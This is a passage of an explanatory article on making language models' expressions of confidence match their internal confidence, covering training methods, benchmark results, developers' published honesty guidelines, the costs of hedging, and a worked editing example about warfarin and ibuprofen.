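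The unusual part is an extra reward for self-knowledge. After answering, the model predicts what share of its scores will match its internal confidence. If the prediction is G and the true share is F, the researchers calculate

Z = 1 − (G − F)²

When a response is more faithful than the average attempt, the extra reward multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by 1 + Z, where Z is higher the closer the model's prediction is to its result. A model that predicts 80% and achieves 80% has its advantage doubled, while one that predicts 30% and achieves 80% has it multiplied by 1.75. For Qwen3-8B, the faithfulness of stated scores was 0.51 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.83 with the extra reward. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.77 to 0.84.

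The table shows average results on ten sets of questions. A faithfulness of 1 would be perfect. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used the *MetaFaith* prompts.

| Model | Faithfulness of wording | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained and rewritten | 0.82 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained and rewritten | 0.83 | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% |
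| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 78% |

The small models ended up more faithful than the large ones but were wrong much more often. After training, the squared-error score for internal confidence was 0.26 for Llama and 0.19 for Qwen, both better than before but worse than Gemini's 0.15.

Rewriting also depends on knowing how confident each hedge sounds. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* describes a similar rewriting step but uses a group of language models to rate how confident each hedge sounds, although ratings from human readers would be safer.

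### What developers ask of their models

Developers now ask for something close to what these methods try to produce in their published guidelines. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its assistant to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and to be faithful to its own confidence by not conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". Anthropic also wants that confidence to be calibrated and based on evidence and sound reasoning, so a sincere but poorly supported "certainly" would still fall short.

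The same document treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or placate people, as a breach of honesty. This would cover some feigned hesitancy, but not vagueness that a model produces out of habit. Anthropic also lists "selective emphasis" and "misleading implicature" as ways to create a false impression. Calling a minor point "crucial" could count as selective emphasis, and omitting a hedge from a doubtful one could count as misleading implicature, but the section on honesty gives no rules for particular words.

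OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version includes the instruction "Express uncertainty", but only as a guideline, the level for defaults. A later version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), does not let personalisation override any principle above that level. If the instruction was still a guideline in that version, a personalised assistant could presumably hedge less than the default.

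Writing down an aim doesn't guarantee that a model will meet it. OpenAI released GPT-5 after the February 2025 version, yet GPT-5's ordinary wording did no better than chance in Tao and colleagues' test. In the puzzle study, GPT-5 asked for clarification on 16.7% of turns and the later GPT-5.5 on only 6.2%. General hedges appeared in fewer than 1% of cases for either model.

### What calibrated wording costs

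Hedges make text longer. Band and colleagues show a paragraph from their trained model about Rory Byrne, a designer of Formula One cars, in which six of the seven sentences express a degree of confidence. A reader who wants to know who Byrne is has to read past "I believe", "I estimate with 75% confidence" and "I also think with 50% likelihood" in the first three sentences. Human raters and reward models also tend to score hedged answers lower, so a developer who adds hedges may lose comparisons with a competitor who doesn't.

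The only booster in the paragraph, "I am certain", introduces the claim that Byrne has had a "profound impact" on Formula One cars. This claim is among the vaguest and would be hard to prove wrong. Band and colleagues acknowledge that their models make a higher proportion of imprecise claims, which still count as correct. A model can therefore become better calibrated partly by making less specific claims.

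Numbers look more exact than words, but readers can misread them too. Consider the statement that a model is 90% confident that Byrne "has won multiple design awards, including the prestigious Loeb Award". The 90% could apply only to Byrne having won multiple awards, or to the whole claim, including the Loeb Award. If it applies only to the multiple awards, and a winner of multiple awards has a 50% chance of having won the Loeb, the whole claim has a 45% chance of being true. A reader who applies the 90% to the whole claim would then be twice as confident as she should be.

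Wording that matches a model's internal confidence also reproduces any error in that confidence. In the puzzle study, GPT-4.1's raw probabilities averaged 97% for moves that were right 53% of the time, so wording that matched them would have attached "I'm almost certain" to those moves. When the researchers asked the model for its probabilities instead, the average fell to 55%, close to its accuracy.

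Developers must also decide which mistakes matter most. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues treated accepting a false answer as worse than rejecting a correct one, which suits a patient asking about warfarin. They acknowledge that this may be the wrong choice where usefulness matters more than safety. Someone collecting ideas for a pub quiz might prefer a few wrong answers to constant warnings.

### An editing test

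A writer or editor can apply the same principle to a single paragraph by asking two questions about each marker. What evidence supports it? Would removing it change what the reader should believe? Suppose an assistant drafts this reply to a patient who takes warfarin:

> It is crucial to note that ibuprofen clearly raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. Paracetamol may perhaps be a better choice, but this is a complex question. One ibuprofen tablet will definitely do no harm.

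| Marker | Evidence behind it | Effect of removing it | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is crucial to note that" | bleeding on warfarin can be serious | none on whether the claim is true | delete it and state the danger |
| "clearly" | the added risk is well established | none, because the plain claim is justified | delete it |
| "may perhaps" | paracetamol is usually safer, but regular use can strengthen warfarin's effect | the reader would miss a real exception | replace it with the exception |
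| "this is a complex question" | none in the text | none | delete it |
| "definitely" | none | the reader would still have an unsupported claim | rewrite the claim |

The revised reply is about as long as the original and gives the patient more to go on:

> Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin, and the bleeding can be serious. Paracetamol is usually safer, but regular use can strengthen warfarin's effect. People on warfarin should ask a pharmacist or doctor before taking even one ibuprofen tablet.
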